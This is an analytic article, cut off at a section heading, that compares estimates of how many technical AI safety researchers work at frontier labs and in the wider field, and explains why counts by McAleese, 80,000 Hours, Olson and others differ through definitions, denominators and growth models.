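# How many researchers work on technical AI safety at frontier labs

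## Who counts as a safety researcher at a frontier lab?

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The term excludes policy, governance and advocacy. Some technical safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the best in the world, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest work at universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and start-ups. Since about 2020 several people have tried to count the full-time researchers. The best-known counts come from Stephen McAleese, who published one in 2022 and another in 2025, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who tallied four companies in 2026. Their results differ several-fold, partly because there is no agreed definition of a safety researcher and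 each had to choose one.

The counts also mix two units, headcount and full-time equivalents (FTEs). Headcount is the number of people a company employs, whatever share of their time goes to the work being counted. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people working half time make one FTE. Many writers compare the safety figure with the number of capabilities staff, the researchers and engineers who make AI models more powerful.

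### What the labs disclose

Labs rarely publish the size of their safety teams, and direct questions have produced few figures. For its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, asked each company to list the teams that focus primarily on technical safety research and give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers on each. xAI reported three people on safety engineering and one on product safety. The Chinese developer Zhipu said the information was confidential. OpenAI mentioned "multiple teams" but gave no number, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not return the survey.

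Later rounds drew more replies but few additional headcounts. For the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but didn't say how many people were on them. They and Meta did the same for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while Google DeepMind left the answer blank. Only xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have given figures in any of the three rounds.

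In December 2025, Z.ai answered "20~30" and listed three teams: evaluation, safety and post-training. Post-training is the stage after a model's main training on text, when engineers shape how it responds to users. In July 2026, Z.ai listed only its Safety Center and answered "10+". Since "10+" is a minimum, and people may have left or moved, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop is real. Most likely, the company changed which teams it counted. The Safety Center's stated mission is wholly "immediate product safety", such as filters and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), so a count limited to forward-looking research would include none of its staff.

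Publications are the obvious substitute for figures from the labs. In 2022, McAleese counted the distinct authors on DeepMind's safety papers and sorted OpenAI's publications by hand. But an author count misses researchers whose safety work is unpublished, and labs have reasons to withhold it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that some safety work also makes models more capable, so publishing it helps competitors, and that publishing a defence can help people get around it. Some work also goes unpublished because nobody wants to write a paper.

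Publications also cannot show what share of a lab's research is safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. One reader objected that the labs keep most of their research on frontier language models private, so the count leaves out the research that matters. Another noticed that the Anthropic sample omitted posts that appear only on the company's separate alignment blog. Finke himself called the link between his measure and what he wanted to know dubious.

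### The rules that counters have stated

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning roughly the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. This excludes work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. McAleese counts anyone who does safety work as a researcher, including research scientists, research engineers and research analysts. Technical research covers machine learning experiments and conceptual work, and he counts governance and policy in a separate, non-technical total. He converts part-timers into full-time equivalents, and includes people in training programmes and master's and doctoral students who study AI safety.

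Benjamin Hilton, who made the estimate that 80,000 Hours published around the same time, kept existential risk as the test but applied it more strictly. He excluded people who were still building skills for a safety career, some of whom McAleese had counted. He also excluded research on other harms from AI that might happen to lower existential risk, and machine learning engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. Hilton called this last boundary uncertain. He had spent about two days on the estimate and doubted that more time would improve it much, because the judgement calls would remain.

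McAleese's 2025 update uses a broader definition that includes organisations working on jailbreaks, robustness (a model's reliability on unusual or hostile inputs) and AI security. It therefore covers misuse by people as well as misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For the labs, McAleese looked for teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from the companies' research agendas and output. He conceded that this method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time.

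Delaney and his co-authors classified papers rather than people. They counted work on "safe AI development", meaning the building of systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. Their rule is broader than McAleese's first one because it covers large-scale harm, not only existential harm. It is narrower in another respect, because it excludes work on preventing model theft and on fixing systems that companies have already released.

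### Hard cases inside a lab

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations to work out how it arrives at its answers, are easier to classify than almost anyone else at a lab. They count under all of these rules, and the Future of Life Institute gives interpretability as an example of safety research.

Whether an engineer who trains a model to follow human preferences counts as a safety researcher depends on the definition. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people judge a model's answers and then adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, that it also makes a model more useful to customers, and that there is "no clear boundary" between safety and capabilities research. Under Hilton's rule, the engineer doesn't count if her job is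 to ship a better assistant. Under McAleese's first definition, it depends on the purpose of her work, which an outsider has to guess. The Future of Life Institute classifies RLHF as immediate product safety and asks companies to describe it separately from fundamental research. The choice of definition matters because, of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were about better use of human feedback, more than in any other category. Some of those 31 concern the supervision of systems too capable for people to check unaided, which most people counting safety researchers would include.

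McAleese's 2025 coverage is broad enough to include people who build misuse filters, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. His 2022 definition includes them only if the filter bears on existential risk. Work on a filter against help with biological weapons plausibly qualifies, but work on a spam filter does not, even though the same team may well build both.

The security engineer protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Delaney and his co-authors put this work outside their scope. McAleese's 2025 list has a category for AI security, but he does not specify whether, at a lab, he would count protecting a model from manipulation or from theft. There is a decent argument for including her, since anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. But this effect on safety is indirect, and Hilton's rule tends to exclude work that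 contributes indirectly.

A content-policy specialist, who decides what a chatbot may discuss, does no technical research, so every technical count excludes her. Most of her work also has too little to do with existential risk to count toward McAleese's non-technical total. She could be included in a broader category such as "safety-oriented roles", the phrase Olson (2026) uses in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which need not be limited to researchers. Olson calls her own figure a rough estimate.

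The last case is a capabilities researcher who spends one day a week on safety. Hilton counts time, so this person adds 0.2 FTE. McAleese wrote in 2022 both that he counts only people who work full-time on safety and that he converts part-timers into FTEs, so his text supports either leaving this person out or counting a fraction. In 2025 he said he would not count a researcher who splits her time this way. The Future of Life Institute asks companies for FTEs but tells them to count each person once, by primary team, so this researcher would again count as zero. At a lab with 500 such researchers, the choice of rule would change the total by 100 FTEs.

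### An invented team of 100

The following team and the three rules are invented, though each rule borrows from real ones. A lab says that 100 people work on safety. Ten of them are capabilities researchers who work on safety one day a week, and the other 90 are full-time.

The narrow rule counts only people who work full-time on technical research into existential risk. The middle rule adds technical work against large-scale misuse and counts part-time contributions by the hour, but it excludes protection against theft and preference training, which it classes as product work. The broad rule is a headcount of everyone on the lab's own list.

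| Group in the invented team | People | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and alignment researchers | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Testers of dangerous capabilities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Builders of misuse filters | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Engineers who train on human preferences | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Security engineers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Content-policy specialists | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
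| Capabilities researchers, one day a week | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **25** | **47** | **100** |

The totals range from 25 to 100 depending on the rule, even though the underlying facts are the same. Adding one group, the preference trainers, to the middle rule's count would raise it from 47 to 67.

The choice of rule affects the ratio of safety to capabilities staff more than it affects the safety count, because people excluded from the safety count are usually added to the capabilities count. If the same lab has 400 more capabilities staff, and the preference trainers and the part-timers' other four days also count as capabilities work, the middle rule gives 47 safety FTEs against 428, or about one to nine. Counting the trainers as safety staff instead gives 67 against 408, or about one to six. The number of capabilities researchers also depends on the definition. McAleese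 counts only people who advance the state of the art, so his figure is far below the 100,000 or more that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had suggested. Under McAleese's rule, an engineer who adapts an existing model for a customer is neither a safety researcher nor a capabilities researcher.

### Three quantities that people confuse

Even with a fixed rule for who counts, "the number of AI safety researchers" can refer to different groups. It may mean safety researchers at frontier labs, or those across the whole field, including universities, non-profits, government institutes and independent researchers. It may also mean everyone employed by organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety.

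Lab researchers are part of the field, so a field total always exceeds a lab total under the same counting rule. The payroll figure, which counts everyone employed at safety organisations, could be larger or smaller than either. It includes an accountant at a safety non-profit but misses a professor who spends all her time on safety in an ordinary computer science department. A reader who works on technical safety in academia raised this problem with McAleese's 2025 figure, which was built up organisation by organisation. The reader expected the figure to miss more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that he had in effect estimated how many people work at safety organisations and used that as a proxy for the size of the field.

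The payroll measure works poorly for frontier labs because most of their employees build or sell products. Anthropic is an awkward case because its reply to the Future of Life Institute referred to its "origin as a safety research lab". Someone who took that description at face value could count the company's entire staff, including its sales department, as safety researchers.

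## How large is the whole field, and how was it counted?

The most recent count of the whole field, from 2025, is about 1,100 FTEs, about 600 of them technical. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collects older figures for technical work, which were much lower: about 50 people in a 2020 Vox article and fewer than 100 in a 2021 presentation. Estimates in forum posts from 2022 were between 100 and 200.

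### McAleese's count of 2022

McAleese replaced these guesses with a count. He listed the organisations he could find, estimated how many full-time safety researchers each one had, and added up the results. He ranked his sources from most to least reliable: web pages that list an organisation's researchers, people who work there, the names on its publications and forum posts, and LinkedIn's employee data. Each row of his tables has a middle estimate, a range he meant as a 95% confidence interval, and a note on how confident he was. For example, he estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley had 25 researchers, with a range of 5 to 50.

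The middle estimates add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. The largest technical row, "Other", covers 80 independent researchers, trainees and students whom he found on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. His first version had counted the forum's authors more crudely, and a reader pointed out that several of the most prominent ones were already counted under their employers. McAleese then went through about six months of authors by hand.

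Readers also persuaded McAleese to lower the total in the non-technical table. One thought about 55 people was more accurate than the 93 it then showed. McAleese deleted two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and lowered the counts for several others, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, which went from 10 to 4.

McAleese gives a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total, which he got by adding up all the low ends and all the high ends. This isn't a 95% interval for the total, because the field would have only 99 researchers if every row were at its low end at once, which is very unlikely unless the errors have a common cause. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the interval would be roughly 200 to 375. But they probably aren't independent, because one person applied one definition throughout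 and may have been too strict or too generous everywhere. The right interval is therefore somewhere between the two, before allowing for organisations missing from the list, which McAleese acknowledged could make the true figures higher.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

In December 2022, Hilton raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 people to around 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical work. He said the increase reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. He got the new figure by averaging three estimates he had made.

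The first estimate used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. Simply counting its entries gives a figure that is far too high. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, got 778 people this way, but warned that many were inactive or worked on existential risks in general. Hilton used the number of staff and researchers at each organisation in the database to estimate how many full-time equivalents worked directly on existential risk from AI.

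Hilton adapted his second estimate from Leech's own model, which works from the top down. Leech started with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who he thought worked on AI, and multiplied by the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work spent on capabilities and S is the share spent on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Nobody has measured any of these four values, and Leech warned readers not to trust the resulting averages. The result is very sensitive to the values chosen. With about 90,000 academics, changing the relevant share by a tenth of a percentage point changes the total by 90 people, or a third of McAleese's technical count.

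People also disagree about whether such academics belong in the count. Leech assumed that each unit of their work was worth 80% less than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem. One reader thought the discount should be much larger, because alignment probably needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it. Another compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because many academics study animals.

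Hilton's third estimate was McAleese's count, with minor changes to how it categorised organisations. The three compare as follows.

| Hilton's input | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
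| **Geometric mean of the three** | **312** | **107** |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. One very high number raises it less than it raises an ordinary average, which would be 348 for the technical column. The two geometric means add up to 419, which is where "around 400" comes from.

McAleese's count is one of three inputs to Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours, so their agreement on about 400, which people sometimes cite, is weaker evidence than it looks. Hilton's method would have given about 460 without McAleese's count and about 340 without Leech's guess about academia, so Leech's guess affects the result more.

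Hilton also estimated how many people work in complementary roles, such as support staff, by using AI Watch's ratio of staff to researchers. 80,000 Hours published this estimate as "around 800", but it is almost uninformative because its 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

### The count of 2025

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, repeated the exercise and got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. He found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited each organisation's website and estimated its size from its team page, LinkedIn profile and output, settling on what he called "an intuitive guess". This time he gave a single figure per organisation instead of a range, so readers can't tell which estimates are more reliable.

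Copies of the post differ. Some still give 620 active technical FTEs, while the latest gives 604. A reader had noticed that Apart Research, a non-profit, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. It now has one row, with 30. The rows add up to 629, of which 25 belong to three groups that McAleese treats as having closed in 2024. (The foot of the table still shows an older total, 645.)

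About 40% of the 604 FTEs work at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The largest of these is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has 31, and the interpretability start-up Goodfire has 29. None of these organisations existed when McAleese made his first count, so this part of the increase is real growth.

The non-technical increase, from 86 to 500, is much harder to interpret because much of the apparent growth comes from a wider definition. Some of it is real too, such as the 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, which dates from 2024. But the count for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25, and a researcher who works there told McAleese that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 (about six people) were relevant to the risks of advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated and offered to reduce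 the figure. The 2025 table also includes 48 FTEs at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, all of which existed before 2022 but were not listed in the earlier table.

### How fast has the field grown?

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year, compared with 28% in his 2022 estimate. Growth may not have slowed, because he changed how he estimated past staff numbers. He had only current sizes and founding dates, so both curves depend on an assumption about how organisations grow. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero at its founding, and in 2025 he assumed that each had been its present size since it started.

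Google DeepMind, which dates from 2010 and has 30 FTEs in the 2025 table, shows the effect.

| Year | FTEs if size was constant (2025 model) | FTEs if growth was linear (2022 model) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30 | 0 |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |

The constant-size assumption makes the early field look too large and its later growth too slow. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. The model gives about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high. He also noted that assuming linear growth would be wrong for organisations that expand quickly and then level off.

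The choice of assumption matters even over three years. Applied to every row of the 2025 table, the constant-size assumption implies about 386 technical FTEs in 2022, while linear growth implies about 130. To reach 604 in 2025, the field would have had to grow by 16% a year from the first figure or by more than 60% a year from the second. McAleese's actual count in 2022 was 277, which implies growth of about 30% a year, but he didn't use the same list or definition in both years. The technical field is clearly growing, but I doubt that these data support a more exact rate than "somewhere in the tens of per cent a year".

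McAleese also checked his old model against the new count. The model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he counted. This is a poor test for two reasons. First, the fitted curve started from about 200 researchers in 2022, although he had counted 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have given about 580, which looks like a much better forecast. Second, the 604 includes groups that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier table. Four of them (the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the university groups of David Bau, Sharon Li and Yaodong Yang) together have 52 FTEs, more than 40% of the gap between prediction and count. The Stanford centre may be there because of the broader definition, since Leech had cited it in 2020 as a place that did relevant work without ever mentioning alignment.

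Another reader thought that the curve had begun to level off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so his data lacked organisations that would start later in 2025. That explains some of the slowdown, but not the drop in 2024. In his table, organisations that started in 2023 account for 136 FTEs, those from 2024 for 83 and those from 2025 for 24. Young organisations have had less time to hire and are harder to find, so the decline may still be an artefact of the data.

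For non-technical work, McAleese reports growth of about 30% a year but also says that a straight line fits the data well. These two claims are inconsistent, because a field that adds the same number of people each year grows by a smaller percentage every year.

Kidd (2025), who helps run MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the number of researchers in the field was growing by 25% a year, which is close to McAleese's figure. This is probably not independent confirmation, because Kidd's post links to McAleese's and Kidd had supplied McAleese with data on organisations.

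### Is the count too low?

Most readers who objected to the 2025 total thought it was too low. An academic at CHAI said it leaves out university researchers, and he put CHAI's own technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the table lists 10. McAleese replied that he might add an "other" category for people his method misses. He had raised a similar concern in March 2024, when Vaipan asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had updated the figure of 400. McAleese extrapolated it at 28% a year to get about 580, but said the true number could be much higher because academia had probably grown faster than new organisations.

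The same CHAI researcher said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The technical table lists one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese accepted that he might have missed organisations and asked for names. Other readers named three missing policy organisations, which he said he had never come across. Kidd mentions about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, while McAleese's two lists have 119 entries, with several organisations on both.

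Another reader tried to estimate how large the undercount may be from changes in McAleese's figures for past years. His 2022 model showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his 2025 model showed more than 100 for the same year. If each recount finds people who had already been in the field for years, the reader argued, the present count is probably also too low, by 50 to 100%. That would put the true number of technical FTEs at roughly 900 to 1,200.

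McAleese replied that he had added organisations and had also switched to the constant-size model. The switch explains nearly all of the change. If both tables use linear growth, the 2022 table gives about 25 FTEs for 2016 and the 2025 table gives about 26. The 2016 revision is therefore not evidence that he keeps finding people he had missed, which was the main support for the 50 to 100% estimate. The count may still be that far off, because it leaves out academics and Chinese groups that nobody has counted.

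80,000 Hours now prefers a much larger number. Its current profile of the problem, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, cites the total of 1,100 and suggests that it may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety (though the Ada Lovelace Institute is a counterexample). The profile's own estimate is that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, though not all of them on AI systems that seek power. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), also written for 80,000 Hours, repeats this estimate. 80,000 Hours shows no calculation for it. The figure is plausible if it covers academics and a wider set of risks, but it shouldn't be compared with the 2022 estimates to measure growth. The profile invites that comparison, and it gives the 2022 estimate as 300, which Hilton had already revised to 400.

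Nobody seems to have repeated the organisation-by-organisation count of the whole field in 2026. Olson's tally from March of that year covers only companies.

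## How many work at the frontier labs, and next to how many others?

In September 2025, McAleese estimated that four frontier labs had 90 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Six months later, Olson reportedly counted about 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Hiring can't plausibly explain a fourfold difference in half a year, so most of it must come from how the two counted.

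### The figures for each lab

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese gave wide ranges for all three labs, and Anthropic's was the only technical row he marked "low" confidence. His middle estimates for the labs add up to 55, a fifth of his technical total. In his tables for 2025, the labs' count had risen to 90, but their share had fallen to about 15% of the total of 604.

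Some readers thought the 2025 figures were too low. One was surprised at how few safety researchers McAleese gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese knew of a few full-time safety teams at the two companies, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and accepted that his figures might be too low because both companies had been growing rapidly. His table lists Anthropic's 40 under interpretability, though the company does other safety research too. Each organisation gets only one category, so this doesn't prove that he left out the other researchers, but if he did, that would explain why the figure looked low.

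Olson's figures are harder to check. She writes in her column that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The specific numbers come from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's machine-written summary of the column. It gives roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%, with about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. According to Mentat, Olson disclosed neither her method nor what she meant by a safety role. A large airliner holds about 370 people, so the summary is consistent with the column, but the numbers are second-hand and unconfirmed.

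| Lab | McAleese 2022 (95% range) | McAleese 2025 | Olson 2026, according to Mentat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | no separate figure |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | about 200 |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | no separate figure |
| Meta | not listed | 5 | not included |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | 2–3 |
| **Total** | **55** | **90** | **about 373** |

The two or three people at xAI roughly match the four the company reported in 2025. Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from 373 leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, while McAleese's figure for the two is 70. A somewhat broader definition could easily explain the difference. But the two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13.

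The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, a survey of the field's research agendas, can't be used to work out how many researchers are at the frontier labs or elsewhere. It gives a range of full-time equivalents for each agenda, but the ranges can't be added up because the agendas overlap, and the labs' entries are blank.

### Fifteen or 200 at OpenAI?

OpenAI was growing quickly, but not enough to explain the gap. One reader of McAleese's 2025 post quoted a figure of about 3,000 employees, and Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about Olson's column, gives about 4,500 for March 2026. If the safety staff had grown in proportion, it would have risen from 15 to about 23.

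Different definitions can explain more of the gap between 23 and 200. Adding the 10 governance researchers whom McAleese lists separately at OpenAI closes only a little of it, but in the invented team of 100, the broadest rule gave a total four times the narrowest. The same factor would turn 23 into about 90, still less than half of 200. The factor of four is only illustrative, and OpenAI may have unusually many people in roles that only a broad rule counts. If definitions don't explain the rest of the gap, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

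There are reasons to distrust both. McAleese had put OpenAI at 20 in 2022, so his figures imply that its safety research shrank while the company grew several times larger. That is possible. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, after less than a year. A few months later, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cited a former researcher who said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) had left. But an outsider who works from research agendas and publications could easily miss the people OpenAI hired afterwards.

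The figure of 200 has a different problem, which is that it seems high compared with the other labs. If OpenAI had 4,500 of the 11,000 employees, safety staff were 4.4% of its workforce but only about 2.7% at the other three labs combined. Those three include Anthropic, which people in the field generally think takes safety more seriously than OpenAI does. McAleese gave Anthropic nearly three times as many safety researchers as OpenAI. Olson may have used a broader definition for OpenAI than for the other labs, or taken the 200 from a company statement that covered many kinds of work.

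Reports of departures are a poor guide to team size, because journalists cover prominent people who leave but rarely their replacements. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* described at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, including that of the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma. Four departures barely change a count of 373, even if the people who left were important to the work.

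The closure of a team can also be a misleading guide to the number of safety researchers. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, but according to Intelligibberish it had only seven members, and they moved to other jobs in the company. They worked to ensure that OpenAI's work benefits humanity, so a strict count of technical researchers may never have included them. A job change within the company can alter the safety count too. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, and become an intern at the company. This left OpenAI's total headcount unchanged but reduced the number of people in senior safety roles by one until somebody took over.

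### All staff, or only the people who build models?

Most comparisons set safety staff against a company's whole workforce, since outsiders can at least find estimates of that. The 2026 estimates for Anthropic also disagree: roughly 2,000 in February (Olson, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*), about 1,500 in March (Intelligibberish) and roughly 5,000 in June (Mentat, *The first frontier lab files*). McAleese's 40 safety researchers would be 2%, 2.7% or 0.8% of these totals. Anthropic was hiring fast and surely didn't lose a quarter of its staff between February and March, so at least one figure is wrong or out of date. The estimates for OpenAI agree better. According to Olson's *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, OpenAI had twice as many employees as Anthropic in February, which implies about 4,000, not far from the 4,500 reported in March.

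A more serious difficulty is that many employees do not work on making models more capable. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the labs' job openings in early March 2026 by type. Within a year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

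Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings don't show how many people a company employs. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. If research were 7% of OpenAI's workforce, the company would have about 315 researchers, and 200 safety researchers would be nearly two thirds of them. That is implausible, so either research is a much larger share of staff than of openings or most of the 200 are not researchers, and both may well be true.

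Not all of the staff outside sales work on capabilities. OpenAI was advertising 21 jobs in chip development, 15 for a consumer device and seven in robotics. A growing number of engineers at both companies help customers use existing models. Chip designers arguably contribute to capabilities, since more computing power makes stronger models possible, but an engineer working on the device's camera does not.

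The labs also differ in which jobs they keep in-house. Google's sales organisation distributes Gemini, Google DeepMind's main family of models, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own. Its safety share will therefore look higher than OpenAI's even if their research teams have the same make-up. Dividing McAleese's figure of 30 researchers by all of Google's 183,000 employees would instead give a share below 0.02%. xAI had 27 openings for work on human data, such as labelling examples for training. Other labs tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly, so xAI's payroll includes workers who may not be on its competitors' payrolls.

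For OpenAI, the choice of denominator changes the result as follows.

| Denominator | People | Share if 15 work on safety | Share if 200 work on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, March 2026 | 4,500 | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| All staff except sales, if sales is 28% | 3,240 | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Research staff, if they are a third of the total | 1,500 | 1.0% | 13.3% |

OpenAI publishes no breakdown of its staff, so the 28% comes from job openings and the one-third figure is an assumption. The number of safety staff is a larger source of uncertainty for OpenAI, because going from 15 to 200 multiplies the share by 13, while counting only research staff instead of all staff triples it.

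Safety staff's share of all employees can also fall without any shift from safety to capabilities. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%, but part of that drop would come from hiring salespeople.

Benjamin Todd's figure of more than 100,000 capabilities researchers has a different scope. He gave it in a 2022 Twitter thread, quoted in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, to argue that AI safety had not become saturated. He compared it with about ten safety groups of about ten researchers each, a ratio of a thousand to one. But 100,000 is roughly Leech's estimate for all academic computer scientists working on AI, most of whom don't build frontier models. McAleese gave a far lower figure but was still almost certain that capabilities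 researchers outnumbered safety researchers. Olson's 373 is less than 0.4% of Todd's figure, about a ninth of the 3.4% that she reportedly got from the labs' own staff.

### Are capabilities teams growing faster?

One reader of McAleese's 2025 post estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's estimate of 21% for technical safety. If the two fields kept growing at 35% and 21% a year, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would double in a little over six years.

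The reader pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years. OpenAI's tenfold increase over four years is nearly 80% a year, compared with 41% for the papers. The figures also measure different things, since the staff totals include sales and support, and the papers come from all of machine learning, including safety research.

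McAleese's 21% doesn't isolate the labs either, because it covers the whole technical safety field. His figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alone rose from 55 to 85 in three years, or about 16% a year. Anthropic's grew by nearly 40% a year and OpenAI's fell. But all three of the 2025 figures lie within the ranges he gave for 2022, so the teams may not have grown at all. McAleese's 55 can't be usefully compared with Olson's 373, because the two counts almost certainly use different definitions. That comparison would give growth of more than 70% a year and could suggest that safety was catching up. The labs' total staff has clearly grown very fast, but outsiders can't work out from these counts whether capabilities teams have grown faster than safety teams.

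### Counting publications instead of people

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to avoid the problem by measuring research output. His language model estimated the probability that each title was about safety. He rounded each probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to see how the safety share had changed over time.

The safety share had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic it had clearly fallen, which surprised Finke most. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from the period around 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

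So few publications are weak evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover 2016 to 2025, about six a year, and the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. Finke also counted every item equally, although a blog post and an indexed paper can take very different amounts of work. He thought Google DeepMind's share was the best guide to how researchers spend their time, because its index lists papers.

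The decline at Anthropic may not be real. If more of the company's safety posts have gone to the alignment blog that Finke missed, his sample would show a decline even if the research hadn't changed. He planned to add the missing posts in a second version. He also suggested that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might have begun to publish more. One reader explained that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its frontier work than it is.

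Secrecy about frontier models has the opposite effect, and probably matters more, because many labs still publish their safety work. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to be published after about six months, but a reader replied that they rarely appear at all. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, who each write one paper a year. If it publishes every safety paper but only a tenth of the capabilities papers, safety papers will make up 100 of its 190 publications, or 53%, although only 10% of its researchers work on safety.

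## Do the numbers show that the field is neglected, or where to work?

People usually cite the counts to argue that one more person will do more good in AI safety than in a crowded field. They reason that AI safety is neglected, meaning it has few people or resources, and that newcomers to any field tend to achieve less than the people before them, who took the best opportunities. A headcount can support only the claim that few people work on AI safety. The claim about newcomers is about how research works, and the conclusion also requires the two fields to be about equally important and equally easy to make progress in.

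### The formula

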